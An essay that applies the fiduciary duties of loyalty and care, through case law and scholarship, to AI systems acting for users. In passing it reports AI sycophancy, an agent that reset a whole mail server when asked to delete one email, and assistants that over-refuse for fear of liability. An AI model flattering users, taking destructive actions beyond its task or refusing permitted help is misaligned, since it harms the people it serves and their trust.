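# Fiduciary duties of loyalty and care as a standard for AI delegates

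## What a fiduciary is and why the law imposes special duties

A fiduciary is a person or firm entrusted with discretion and legally bound to use it for the benefit of someone else, called the principal (or, in some professions, the client, patient or beneficiary). Trustees, lawyers, guardians and company directors are fiduciaries, and so are many financial advisers. They owe the principal two main duties, loyalty and care. Loyalty means serving the principal's interests, without unauthorised conflicts of interest or unauthorised profit. Care means acting with the skill, diligence and prudence that the role requires. AI systems have begun to do some of the same work, and lawyers and computer scientists now ask whether the same duties could govern it.

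Suppose a saver hands her $200,000 pension to an adviser and gives him discretion, meaning the freedom to choose the investments. Two funds hold nearly the same shares. One charges 0.2% a year, while the other charges 1.2% and pays the adviser a commission. He picks the second. He calls every quarter and patiently explains the markets, the pension grows by 7% in a good year, and the saver is delighted with him. But she has paid about $2,000 more in fees that year than she needed to, and she would need a fair amount of the knowledge she hired him for to notice.

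The Harvard law professor Robert Sitkoff considers in two papers whether a client could protect herself without a special body of law. In *The Fiduciary Obligations of Financial Advisors Under the Law of Agency* (2013), which the investment firm Federated Investors sponsored, he points out that she cannot write full instructions in advance, because nobody knows what markets will do, and an adviser who has no discretion is hardly worth hiring. Nor can she judge him by results alone, since a falling market hurts good portfolios along with bad ones. If she pays him by performance, she tempts him to take more risk than she can tolerate.

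Commissions narrow the gap between an agent's interests and the owner's, but they never close it. *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law* (Sitkoff, 2014) borrows the example of an estate agent on a 5% commission. With another $100 of effort, the agent could raise the sale price by $1,000. The owner would want him to make that effort, but he would collect only $50, so he doesn't. At 5%, $100 of effort pays off for him only if it adds more than $2,000 to the price. His interests would fully align with the owner's only if he bought the house himself, and then he would no longer be acting for someone else.

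### The duties, and why the main ones are so general

A contract can fully specify a few services. *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law* gives the example of escrow, in which someone holds property until an agreed condition is met. But an investment manager's work depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee, so the contract can describe it only in general terms, and fiduciary duties cover what the contract leaves out.

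The standard American statement of them for agents is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of case law that courts often consult. Agency in this legal sense arises when one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees to do so. The agent must then act loyally for her benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Some companion duties go with loyalty and care:

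- **Obedience:** the agent must stay within the authority that the principal gave and comply with her lawful instructions.
- **Confidentiality:** the agent may not use or pass on her confidential information for his own purposes or a third party's.
- **Disclosure:** an agent who wants her consent to a conflict of interest must tell her the facts that would reasonably affect her judgment. LawShelf's *The Principal Agent Relationship*, a teaching summary, adds a wider duty to make a reasonable attempt to give her relevant information, conflict or no conflict.

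Courts judge care objectively, by comparing the fiduciary with a reasonable or prudent person in like circumstances. If the client hired him for a special skill, they compare him with a prudent person who has that skill. Sincere effort is therefore no defence for an incompetent adviser. Rhee (2025) finds that the classic duty of loyalty works the same way in every field of law, while the duty of care has developed in several different ways. Sitkoff sees more variation in fiduciary duties as a whole. Trust law is generally stricter than company law. He attributes this to ease of exit, since a shareholder in a listed company can quickly sell her shares, while the beneficiary of a family trust may be unable to leave.

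Lawyers distinguish rules from standards, and the distinction matters when writing fiduciary duties for a machine. A rule defines a breach in advance, such as a trustee mixing trust money with her own. A standard, such as "act prudently", leaves a judge to decide afterwards, considering all the circumstances. Standards get more individual cases right, but rules are easier to apply and more predictable. The drawback of rules is that a clever adviser can look for loopholes in them.

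Fiduciary law uses both rules and standards. Loyalty and care are standards, and courts and legislatures have added narrower duties under them, many of them rules, for recurring situations. A client whose adviser kept no accounts can cite the rule on record-keeping without having to prove that prudence requires accounts. If the adviser has abused his position in a way that no rule covers, she can still rely on the duties of loyalty and care. When enough advisers commit the same abuse, courts or legislatures tend to adopt a rule against it. The narrower duties differ by profession. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) lists best execution of instructions for investment advisers, protection of confidences for lawyers, and informed consent in health care.

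### Two routes to fiduciary status

Some people are fiduciaries because of the position they hold. Trustees, guardians, lawyers, company directors and legal agents all owe fiduciary duties on this basis, so a court does not need to ask whether a particular client trusted her lawyer. The saver's adviser is probably in this group too. He has authority to trade on her account, so he may well be her agent at common law, and Sitkoff notes that this can be true whatever label the securities statutes give him.

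If the adviser instead only recommends investments and the client places the orders herself, he may belong to no fiduciary category, and a court would decide from the facts of the relationship whether he owes her fiduciary duties. In *Burdett v. Miller*, a 1992 decision of a federal appeals court, Judge Richard Posner accepted that investment advisers are not fiduciaries as a class. The court still imposed the duties on the defendant because he had presented himself as expert and trustworthy, the plaintiff had placed her confidence in him, and he had gained influence over her through claimed expertise that she could not monitor.

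Australian courts put more weight on what the adviser took on. Owens (2026), in a paper published by the Federal Court of Australia, quotes a recent appellate formulation under which a person is a fiduciary when and insofar as he has undertaken a function for another, or assumed a responsibility to her, in a way that reasonably entitles her to expect him to act in her interest and set aside his own and everyone else's. This undertaking can be express or implied. The phrase "insofar as" matters because the same person can be a fiduciary for one task and an ordinary trader for the next.

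Courts usually recognize a new occupation as fiduciary through the fact-based route. This route is the less predictable of the two, because different judges give different weight to features such as trust, influence and reliance.

### Why the law bothers

Most commercial dealings don't involve fiduciary duties. A car dealer must not lie, but he has no duty to send the customer to a better car across the road. Legal scholars disagree about why an adviser or a trustee should owe more.

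Sitkoff explains fiduciary law in economic terms, as a response to agency problems. An agency problem exists whenever one person engages another to take discretionary actions that affect her welfare and that she can only partly observe. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs, and on this account fiduciary law reduces them through deterrence. The adviser acts freely at the time, but the client may later ask a court to examine whether he acted in her interest, and the prospect of having to pay deters him from acting against it. Sitkoff names Cooter and Freedman's *The Fiduciary Relationship* (1991) and a later article by Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel as founding works. Both sides gain from this deterrence, as a calculation in the New Palgrave entry illustrates. Someone who sees a 50% chance that a manager will embezzle her $100 will hand it over only if she expects to gain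 more than $50 from the arrangement. Reducing the chance of embezzlement makes delegations worthwhile that would otherwise never have happened.

Easterbrook and Fischel (1993), in *Contract and Fiduciary Duty*, extended the economic account by denying that fiduciary duties are special. On their view, the duties are the contract terms that the parties would have written themselves if bargaining had cost nothing, so parties who want other terms should be free to write them. Alces (2021) describes how courts use "gap fillers" more generally to work out obligations that a contract leaves unspecified.

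Most fiduciary duties yield to a contrary agreement, and even the duty of loyalty can be relaxed if an informed principal consents. But some of the rules are mandatory. Easterbrook and Fischel claimed that in trust law all rules are "freely variable by contract in advance", and Sitkoff says they were wrong. In *McNeil v. McNeil* (2002), a trust document provided that no court could review the trustees' decisions. The Delaware Supreme Court reviewed them anyway, reasoning that a trust without any binding obligation is a trust in name only, and closer to a gift. Sitkoff defends the mandatory rules on economic grounds. He argues that few principals know enough for a total waiver to mean much, and that outsiders who deal with a trustee need to know what sort of arrangement they face. He concedes that the argument is weaker for companies, whose founders file public documents and tend to be better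 informed.

Guardians are a further difficulty for the contract view, because a small child hasn't agreed to anything. Defenders of the view can reply that the bargain was always hypothetical, consisting of the terms reasonable parties would have agreed to. This reply saves the theory but weakens it, because the duty then rests on a judge's idea of reasonable terms instead of actual agreement.

The legal scholar Lionel Smith (2024) argues in *The Cough Drops on Loyalty* that fiduciary relationships are distinguished by powers held for someone else's benefit, such as a trustee's power to sell land or a lawyer's power to settle a client's claim. In his view, the main task of fiduciary law is to regulate how these powers are used, and the rules on conflicts and profits support that task. The holder alone decides whether and how to use the power, but she may not use it for a purpose other than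 the one for which she received it. A court hearing a complaint that she did so examines her motive and does not judge whether the decision was a good one.

This theory explains more directly than deterrence does why it is wrong for a trustee to use the power for her own ends even when the beneficiary loses nothing. It also extends beyond private law. The Squire Law Library's notice of Smith's book, *The Law of Loyalty* (2023), describes a single set of principles that covers both public and private law. *Fiduciaries Then and Now* (2021), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, objects to this merging of fiduciaries with other holders of power because the duties of loyalty in the two settings differ significantly. *Burdett* is also awkward for the theory, because the court there relied on influence and expertise. A defender of the theory has to either stretch "power" to include influence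 over a person's choices or hold that the court used the wrong label.

### What the theories predict for an AI delegate

An AI delegate is an AI system that advises or acts with discretion on a person's behalf. The more common term is "AI agent", but "agent" also has a legal meaning and a looser economic one, and a program can be an agent in the computing sense without being one in law or economics. The developer is the company that trains the underlying model, and the deployer is the company that offers it to users as a product. An AI laboratory that runs its own chatbot is both, but if a pension firm builds an assistant on a model licensed from a laboratory, the laboratory is the developer and the firm is the deployer.

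Research groups have begun to connect such systems with fiduciary law. The NYU Information Law Institute, in *AI and Accountability*, describes work on verifying that AI systems comply with duties of loyalty and care in fields where those duties already exist. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports want open frameworks for evaluating the loyalty and care of AI agents that carry out transactions for consumers. Benthall and Shekman define a "Fiduciary AI" as one that upholds the duties its operator owes, so the legal burden stays with a person or a firm.

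Give the saver an AI delegate in place of her adviser, and the theories come apart.

On the agency-cost account, the law imposes fiduciary duties because clients have trouble checking the work done for them. An AI assistant's choice of fund is about as hard for a client to check as a human adviser's, so the case for fiduciary duties carries over, and it grows stronger as the system gets more discretion. A complete log of the system's steps would weaken the case only if the client could read and judge it, and people delegate largely because they can't judge such work themselves. Deterrence also requires someone who will respond to the threat of liability, which points towards the companies behind the system.

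Under the contract view, a court looks first to the terms of service. If they don't address the question, the court asks what the user and company would have agreed to. Benthall and Shekman note that on this theory a fiduciary should charge a premium for the opportunities given up out of loyalty. A company could argue that the user of a free assistant never paid for loyalty. It could also disclaim the duty entirely in its terms. Sitkoff's mandatory core would limit such a disclaimer, but only if the relationship already counts as fiduciary.

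Smith looks for a power held on her behalf. Authority to trade her account is such a power, and the duty would attach even if she could watch every trade, because the wrong lies in using her power for someone else's ends. His test of motive is harder to apply to software, since a court would have to decide whose motives count when software makes the choice. On a strict reading, an assistant that only answers questions holds no such power, however heavily she relies on it. Under the agency-cost account, that assistant would be in much the same position as the adviser in *Burdett*, while an Australian court would first ask whether anyone had undertaken to act in her interest.

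## The duty of loyalty

Once a court treats someone as a fiduciary, it applies two old rules. The no-conflict rule forbids him to put himself in a position where his interest conflicts, or might conflict, with the principal's. The no-profit rule forbids him to keep any gain he makes through his position. He is liable even if he meant well and the principal lost nothing, unless she gave her informed consent.

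The saver's adviser in the pension example broke both rules when he took the commission. It gave him a reason to prefer the more expensive fund, and he earned it by using discretion the saver had given him. He would have broken the rules even if the more expensive fund had outperformed the cheaper one. Elsewhere in private law, someone who has done no harm usually has nothing to pay. Judges have nevertheless enforced these rules without requiring harm for three hundred years, even though the fiduciary in most of the leading cases had a fairly sympathetic story.

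### Four cases on honest fiduciaries

In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of the profits of Romford Market for a child. Before it ran out, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because a child's promise to pay the rent was not binding, so the trustee took the new lease himself. Lord Chancellor King ordered him to hand it over to the child, along with the profits he had made since the renewal, even though nobody had proved fraud and the child could not have got the lease. Lord King admitted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he worried about what trustees would do if a landlord's refusal freed them to renew for themselves. A trustee who wanted the lease would have little reason to press the landlord on the child's behalf, and a court would rarely find out how hard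 he had tried.

*Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928) extended this strictness to business partners. Walter Salmon had a twenty-year lease of a Manhattan hotel. Morton Meinhard put up half the money to convert the building and took a share of the profits, while Salmon ran the business. A few months before the lease ended, the landowner offered Salmon a new one that also covered the neighbouring land and could last for eighty years. Salmon accepted through a company he owned and didn't tell Meinhard. New York's highest court, by four votes to three, gave Meinhard a share of just under half in the new lease. According to Baron's *Self Dealing Trustees and the Exoneration Clause* (1998), the court held that joint venturers owe each other the finest loyalty because their relationship is fiduciary. Judge Cardozo thought that Salmon had very likely acted in good faith. But Salmon had received the offer because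 he managed the property, and by keeping it secret he denied Meinhard any chance to bid. The dissenting judges thought that the two men had agreed to share only the original lease and that their duties ended when it did.

The fiduciaries in *Boardman v Phipps* (1966) made their principal richer. Langbein (2005), in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, sets out the facts. A trust owned just over a quarter of the shares in a private company. Boardman, the trust's solicitor, and a member of the family planned to reorganise the company and sell off part of it. The plan needed more shares, which the trust declined to buy, so the two men bought them with their own money, using what they had learned while representing the trust. The plan succeeded. The trust gained about £47,000 and the two men about £75,000. The House of Lords ruled, by three to two, that they must account for their profit,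 but allowed them generous pay for their work. Everyone accepted that the men had been honest. The majority objected that they had obtained the information through the trust, and that the trustees might later have wanted Boardman's advice on whether to try to buy the shares after all, which he could hardly have given impartially while buying them himself.

The UK Supreme Court had a chance to soften these rules in *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025). A principal had appointed three men to pursue a lucrative business opportunity, and they pursued it for themselves. Blackstone Chambers' *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025) puts their profit at around $170 million. They had to hand this over, less a 25% allowance for their work. Taylor Wessing's *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025) gives the sum ordered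 as $134 million, somewhat more than those round figures imply.

The men argued for a "but-for" test, under which a fiduciary could keep any profit he would have made had he behaved properly. All seven judges rejected it. According to 4 New Square's *The no-profit rule and but-for causation* (2025), a fiduciary is liable for a profit sufficiently linked to his duty, even if the principal would have consented if asked. XXIV Old Buildings' *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd [2025] UKSC 10* explains that the rule also covers profits that derive from the relationship but are made after it has ended.

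The law disregards what the fiduciary might have earned otherwise because it treats the profit as if it belonged to the principal (Middleton and Graves, *No causation defence for self-interested fiduciaries*, 2025). On that basis, he is returning her property. The rule also has a practical justification, since a court would otherwise have to reconstruct what might have happened largely from the fiduciary's own evidence. The judges left any significant reform to Parliament (Lewis Silkin, *Supreme Court upholds strict fiduciary profit rule in Rukhadze v Recovery Partners*, 2025).

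### A car dealer is not a fiduciary

These rules are too harsh to apply to everyone who helps a customer. In August 2025, less than five months after *Rukhadze*, the same court limited their scope in *Hopcraft v Close Brothers*, which combined three appeals.

Each customer had little financial experience and had bought a second-hand car on credit. The dealer also arranged the loan, and the lender paid him a commission that he disclosed only in part or not at all. The customers sued the lenders for bribing the dealers and for helping them breach a duty of loyalty to their customers. The Court of Appeal held that the dealers, as finance brokers, owed their customers a fiduciary duty. RPC's *The Supreme Court puts the brakes on motor finance claims* (2025) describes lenders' relief when the Supreme Court disagreed. Mondaq's *Supreme Court issues its decision in Hopcraft motor finance commission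 appeal* explains that both claims failed because the dealers had never taken on a duty of loyalty.

A car dealer wants to sell at a profit, and his customer knows it. He still has that aim when he offers to find her a loan, since the loan lets her buy the car. She may trust him, and he may know far more about credit than she does, but neither fact means he has undertaken to put her interest first. The defendant in *Burdett* also knew more than his client, but he had presented himself as an adviser.

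One of the three buyers, Marcus Johnson, still won, because British consumer credit law lets a court reopen an unfair relationship between lender and borrower. Cooley's *UK Supreme Court Clarifies Law on Commissions* treats this as a separate issue from fiduciary duty. The commission on Johnson's loan came to 55% of the total charge for credit, and nobody had told him its size. So a customer can have a remedy for unfair treatment even if the seller never owed her loyalty. By the same reasoning, a shop's chatbot that helps customers choose a loan would be much like the dealer, while an assistant that its deployer advertises as working for the user would be more like the defendant in *Burdett*.

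### Sole interest or best interest

American trust law has an especially strict version of these rules. A trustee must administer the trust *solely* in the interest of the beneficiary. If he buys trust property for himself, the beneficiary can undo the sale, and the court will not hear evidence that the price was fair. Lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule.

Langbein thinks the reasons for the rule no longer hold. The English Court of Chancery settled it around 1800, when that court was very bad at finding facts. Witnesses answered written questions that lawyers had drafted in advance, and the lawyers could not cross-examine them or ask further questions if they learned something unexpected. If a judge can't tell a fair deal from a crooked one, it makes some sense to strike down both. Modern courts hear live witnesses and can order people to produce documents. Modern trustees keep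 detailed records and must volunteer important information to beneficiaries.

Langbein also collects cases in which the rule hurt the people it is meant to protect, or punished someone who had helped them. In *In re Will of Gleeson* (1955), a landowner died fifteen days before the planting season. Her trustee, Colbrook, had rented the land from her for the previous two years. Good tenants were hard to find at short notice, so he rented it to himself for one more year, after telling two of the beneficiaries. An Illinois court accepted that he had been honest but made him give up his profit on the crop. In *In re Kilmer's Will* (1946), an executor named Ely wanted to hold out for a better price on a building. His colleagues agreed, on condition that he buy it himself at the price already offered if the better deal fell through. The deal did fall through, and he bought the building. Years later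 a New York court undid the sale, even though it found that the price had been fair and everyone had acted in good faith. The judge feared that a less honest executor would copy the arrangement. Baron endorsed the decision, and Langbein calls the endorsement gullible.

The rule also has many exceptions. A bank that acts as trustee may deposit the trust's money with itself, invest it in the bank's own funds and charge for extra services. Any trustee may also ask a court to approve a conflicted deal in advance, and the judge then considers whether the deal is in the beneficiary's best interest. Langbein argues that a judge who can answer that question before the deal can answer it afterwards. He would keep the presumption that a conflicted trustee has been disloyal, but let the trustee rebut it by proving that the trustee entered the transaction prudently and in the beneficiary's best interest.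 The court would apply the standard of what a prudent trustee would have thought at the time. A trustee who could safely have asked for approval first but didn't would have to pay the beneficiary's reasonable legal costs.

Melanie Leslie, a law professor at Cardozo, defended the old rule in a direct reply to him, *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule*, in the *William & Mary Law Review* (2005). She also gives reasons for bright lines in *Trusting Trustees* (Leslie, 2005), which argues against letting trustees write themselves out of their duties. Under such a rule, a trustee who buys trust property is in breach, and the person who set up the trust doesn't have to foresee every way he might cheat. A clear rule also helps trustees see self-dealing as something that isn't an option, much as most people on a crowded bus never calculate whether a stranger's wallet is worth stealing. Leslie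 fears that trustees who see others profit from conflicts will start to calculate. Beneficiaries often can't leave, and they have no share price in which to see signs of trouble. In *Helping Nonprofits Police Themselves*, Leslie adds that company law can afford to be more relaxed because markets do some of the monitoring.

Langbein responds to the argument about monitoring that beneficiaries find careless investment just as hard to detect as disloyalty, yet a court will listen to a trustee who says that he was careful. I don't think the parallel quite holds.

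Unlike a careless trustee, who gains nothing from his carelessness, a conflicted trustee has a motive to prepare his defence before he acts, and he also writes the records that the court will later read. Better court procedure helps only a beneficiary who suspects something and can afford to sue. Still, the results in *Gleeson* and *Kilmer* are hard to like, and Colbrook had barely two weeks in which to ask a court for approval. Leslie points to decisions that spared amateur trustees, although the judges in those cases tended to avoid the rule on technical grounds, such as implied permission from the person who created the trust. How many good deals the strict rule prevents for each bad one is an empirical question, but both scholars argue mainly from decided cases and incentives.

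The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute for American states, keeps the strict rule for a trustee's own dealings but makes the presumption rebuttable when the trustee deals with relatives. The model statute for agents acting under a power of attorney is already close to Langbein's position. JD Supra's *Sole interest or best interest* quotes its provision that an agent who acts carefully for the principal's best interest is not liable "solely because the agent also benefits". An AI delegate that pays bills and moves savings for a living person resembles such an agent more than a trustee, so the milder rule may be the more natural starting point in America. In England, *Rukhadze* supports the strict rule.

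### When the conflicted advice is the best advice

In a variant of the pension example, the fund that pays the commission is the better one. It charges 0.2% a year and pays the adviser $300, while its nearest rival charges 0.4% and pays him nothing. He recommends the cheaper fund without mentioning the $300, and the saver is $400 a year better off.

Under the English rule, she can keep the fund and claim the $300. His argument that he would have recommended it anyway fails under *Rukhadze*. Under Langbein's rule, he has a good defence, and she has no obvious complaint. The strict result looks like a windfall for her, but he could have avoided it by telling her about the commission and getting her agreement.

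The strict rule looks better when the adviser has many clients. Suppose he has fifty, and for each one, two funds are so close that a prudent adviser could choose either. He always chooses the one that pays him a commission. Each recommendation could pass the best-interest test on its own, and the bias appears only when someone compares all fifty. Taking away the commission removes the temptation, so no one has to spot the pattern. This matters more for software, because a single deployer's assistant may make the same close choice for a million people.

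Galoob and Leib argue in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out* that loyalty depends partly on how a fiduciary deliberates and on how that deliberation connects with what he does. On their view, an adviser who chose a fund for its commission was not loyal, even if it happened to be the best fund.

### When a delegate serves two principals

A shopper will pay up to $500 for a used bicycle, and its owner will accept as little as $400. Both tell their limits to the same delegate. Using the owner's limit to help the shopper would betray the owner's confidence, but keeping quiet would withhold a fact that could save the shopper up to $100. The delegate makes no money from the choice, and no price between $400 and $500 is best for both the shopper and the owner.

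English law deals with conflicts between two principals through consent and, when consent is not enough, withdrawal. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), a solicitor acted for a couple buying a house and also for their lender. Lord Justice Millett explained that a fiduciary needs the informed consent of both principals if their interests may conflict. Even then he must not favour one over the other, and if he can no longer serve one without failing the other, he may have to stop acting for at least one of them. The solicitor had wrongly told the lender that the buyers were not taking out a second mortgage. The court held that he had been careless but not disloyal, because the lender knew he also acted for the buyers and he had made the mistake without intending to favour them.

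American pension law handles conflicts of interest by ranking the interests, so the fiduciary need not withdraw. It lets a company's own officers run its employees' pension plan, though they also owe loyalty to the company, as long as they put the plan's members first. Langbein cites *Donovan v. Bierwirth*, in which a federal appeals court accepted that the officers' decisions might incidentally benefit the company, provided that they had concluded after a careful and impartial investigation that the decision was best for the members. Ranking would not help the delegate with the bicycle, who owes the same duty to each side. The shopping agents that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab wants to evaluate would be in his position if one system bargained for both the consumer and the vendor. Using separate systems that could not see each other's instructions would protect both sides' confidences,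 but the company behind them would still need to show that it had not biased either system.

### When an adviser flatters to be kept on

A widow appoints a retired accountant as her agent to look after her savings. He takes no fee or commission, but he enjoys their weekly lunches and likes being the person she turns to. She has put 60% of her money into the company where her husband worked, and she is proud of the investment. He thinks it is reckless, but he tells her she has a good eye.

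The no-profit rule doesn't help here, since no court will order an adviser to account for lunches. The no-conflict rule fits a little better, because the adviser's wish to stay on conflicts with his duty to warn his client. But almost every adviser wants to keep his clients, and the law also allows most advisers to charge for their work. If wanting to be kept on were itself a forbidden conflict, hardly any professional could comply with the rule.

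The client's easiest claim is for breach of the duty of care. A prudent accountant would have warned her about holding so much in one company, and she doesn't need to prove why hers kept quiet. If the company fails, she can try to recover what a proper warning would have saved. He may also have breached the duty of loyalty. The solicitor in *Mothew* made a mistake, but the accountant knew the truth and hid it for his own benefit, which is much closer to bad faith. On Galoob and Leib's account, he is disloyal even if the shares double in value.

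In a subtler case of flattery, the widow prefers a fund slightly worse than the one the adviser would have picked, though many competent advisers would be content with it. He calls it an excellent choice and doesn't mention the better one. He has probably not breached the duty of care, because the fund falls within the range of reasonable advice. He could have breached the duty of loyalty, but only if that duty governs his reasons as well as his gains, which scholars dispute. She would also have to prove those reasons with no commission or secret payment as evidence. If he instead praises her judgment but tells her plainly that the other fund is better, he has breached neither duty, however much he praises her.

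Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It resembles the accountant's conduct more than the car dealer's, except that a company offering an assistant by subscription does earn money when the user stays.

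## The duty of care

Suppose the widow's accountant had done his job and told her to sell most of her shares in her husband's old company. She spreads the money across several funds, and the next year the funds fall by 15% while the company's shares double. She would be richer if she had ignored him, but she has no claim against him, because courts judge care by what a fiduciary did with the facts he had, or should have had, when he acted. If he keeps quiet and the shares double, he has been careless, but she has no loss to recover.

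### The trustee's standard

The American rule for trustees began with a $50,000 trust that McLean left to support his wife. After her death the capital was to go to Harvard College and the Massachusetts General Hospital. The trustees, two relatives, could buy government debt, bank shares or other stock, as they thought best. They chose manufacturing and insurance shares, which fell in value, and the two institutions asked the surviving trustee to make up the loss.

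In *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory* (1830), Justice Putnam rejected the argument by the college and the hospital that trustees should avoid investing in trading companies because the capital might be lost. He answered that any investment carried that risk. Government credit had sunk badly in the last war, and a buyer of land could find that the seller had never owned it. A trustee had to act faithfully, use sound discretion, and manage the money as prudent and intelligent people manage their own long-term savings. It counted in the trustees' favour that McLean, whose will created the trust, had put nearly half his own wealth into manufacturing. But Putnam added that they could not have bought lottery tickets even if McLean had been a lucky gambler.

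Later courts and legislatures made this flexible rule much more rigid. Some states drew up lists of approved investments, and courts ruled out second mortgages and new ventures. According to the law firm Wiggin, critics complained that the rule protected the nominal value of capital, which inflation erodes, and discouraged growth because courts considered each asset in isolation. Begleiter, in *Does the Prudent Investor Need the Uniform Prudent Investor Act*, calls the 1990s reforms a revolution after 160 years in which the fundamentals had hardly changed.

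The main reform was the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model statute for the states. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995) reprints its official comments. Under the Uniform Act, a court looks at the whole portfolio, so a start-up's shares may be imprudent for a trust that owns nothing else but sensible as 2% of a large trust's portfolio. The Act forbids no type of investment outright. The trustee must choose a level of risk that suits the trust, which will be lower for an elderly widow of modest means than for a young heir to a fortune.

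He must also diversify, unless there is a good reason not to, such as keeping a family business. According to the comments, investors in a start-up expect a higher return for the greater risk of losing their money, but owning too few companies adds risk without raising the expected return. Someone who held only international oil shares during the 1973 embargo took losses that domestic oil and coal shares would have partly offset. The widow, with 60% of her money in one company, is taking the same kind of uncompensated risk.

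Trustees must also keep costs down. According to the comments, "Wasting beneficiaries' money is imprudent." A trustee who bought the 1.2% fund when a nearly identical one cost 0.2% would have trouble defending the choice even if he took no commission.

### How far a profession can set its own standard

A judge can form some view of a share portfolio but can't easily tell whether a surgeon should have operated, so English courts rely heavily on what other doctors do. *Differentiating Negligent Standards of Care in Diagnosis* recounts how Mr Justice McNair instructed the jury in *Bolam v Friern* (1957). He told them that a doctor needs only the ordinary skill of a competent practitioner, and isn't negligent if he followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. When doctors disagree, a patient can't win just by finding experts who would have done something else. Under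 *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1985), she also can't win by showing that her operation turned out to be unnecessary.

The danger is that a profession will excuse its own bad habits. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords held that expert opinion must have a logical basis. According to *Reasonable expectations of privacy in non-disclosure of familial genetic risk*, this requirement preserves the court's final say. The Lords expected judges to reject such opinion only rarely, and they didn't reject it in *Bolitho* itself. English courts no longer defer to doctors on the separate question of what to tell patients about the risks of treatment.

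American judges have sometimes gone further. The best-known case is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928. They passed a safe harbour in fair weather, ran into a gale, and each lost a barge. A radio forecast that evening would have warned them, but the masters' own sets were out of order and the tug company hadn't supplied any. Although only one line on the coast supplied radios, Judge Learned Hand held the company partly liable, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A reliable radio was cheap. Hand also had unusually good evidence of what prudence required, since an earlier, milder forecast had influenced four other tows to shelter that afternoon. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a Washington court applied similar reasoning to eye doctors, who did not routinely test patients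 under forty for glaucoma.

Section 8.08 of the *Restatement of Agency (Third)* extends the expert's standard of care to agents who only claim to have a special skill. A bookkeeper who calls himself a pensions expert owes his client a pensions expert's care, even if he never trained as one.

### Why courts are easier on carelessness than on disloyalty

The duty of care is lenient compared with the rule in *Keech* and *Boardman*. The court hears the fiduciary's reasons, the principal has to show a loss, and the person who creates a trust can lower the standard in advance.

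Putnam worried that nobody sensible would agree to be a trustee if he had to cover every loss from a fall in the market. Those who did agree would hold the safest assets they could find, and beneficiaries would earn lower returns. Beneficiaries want a trustee to take some risks, but they have no similar reason to want him to take secret commissions. A court can usually establish whether a trustee took a commission, but it is harder to tell whether he was careless or just unlucky, especially for a judge who already knows how things turned out.

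But losing $20,000 through a trustee's inattention harms the beneficiary as much as losing it to a crooked deal. Carelessness can also be selfish. The estate agent in Sitkoff's example saved himself $100 of effort at the owner's expense, and an adviser who never reads a fund's accounts saves himself time. The leniency is much easier to defend when a trustee researched a risky decision that went wrong than when he skipped the research, and courts can be severe about skipped research. In *Estate of Collins*, a California case cited in the comments to the uniform act, trustees lent money on a second mortgage over undeveloped land without having the land valued, and relied on an unaudited financial statement. The court made them pay for the losses.

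The case for leniency is weaker in some respects for a company that runs an AI delegate. One bad year could have ruined McLean's relatives, but a company with a million users can insure itself and build the cost of errors into its price. Care is also easier to measure in software. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) points out that a system's accuracy can be compared with a benchmark, while loyalty is hard to judge from results alone. A company can also skimp deliberately to make money, for example by quietly giving subscribers on cheaper plans less computing power. Cheong, Hua and colleagues count this as a breach of loyalty in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*.

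Putnam's worry about excessive caution still applies. A company that had to pay for every bad result would probably make its assistant refuse hard questions and recommend a professional, which is little help to someone who can't afford one.

### Choosing a baseline for an AI delegate

Cheong and colleagues argue that there is no established norm of care against which to measure an AI system under section 8.08. Licensing exams, malpractice cases, professional codes and insurers who price mistakes establish what counts as normal care among brokers or surgeons. AI systems have benchmarks, but developers use them to rank models, and a court can't tell from a score how much error is acceptable. The argument seems too pessimistic as a point of law, because Hand set a standard for tugs even though there was no settled custom about radios.

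Their evidence on reliability is harder to answer. They cite Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 14 leading agents and found that 18 months of gains in accuracy had not brought comparable gains in consistency from one run to the next. In another study they cite, an agent that was supposed to delete one email reset the entire mail server.

Suppose human advisers serving 10,000 pension clients give 300 of them poor recommendations in a year, each costing the client $2,000. An AI delegate serving the same clients would give only 100 such recommendations, but twice a year it would misread a request to withdraw $5,000 and cash in the client's whole pension, leaving her with a $60,000 tax bill. Total losses would be $320,000 with the delegate and $600,000 with the human advisers, but two of the delegate's clients would suffer a disaster that no human adviser would have caused.

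An **ordinarily prudent person** is the least demanding baseline. Most savers are not good at choosing funds, so many of the 100 poor recommendations would meet it. Cashing in the two pensions would still fall short, because anyone reading the request would have seen the figure. But the baseline is too low for a delegate, since a client who needed only ordinary prudence could have managed the pension herself.

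Section 8.08 suggests comparing a delegate with a competent human professional when its deployer presents it as an adviser. By that standard, some of the 100 recommendations would be breaches because no competent adviser could have made them. The recommendations to cash in pensions clearly would be. The delegate's good average would not excuse them, just as a surgeon's record of successful operations does not excuse operating on the wrong knee.

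That seems hard on a deployer who has cut its clients' losses almost in half. The deployer's better argument is that the court should examine the decision to release the system, which may well have been reasonable given the record. But the deployer could have made the system ask for confirmation before cashing in more than a tenth of a pension. The check would be almost no burden, and on Hand's reasoning, other deployers' failure to use one would be no excuse. The second disaster would be harder to defend, because by then the deployer should know about the fault. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* explains that English law takes account of a defendant's knowledge when it goes beyond the ordinary.

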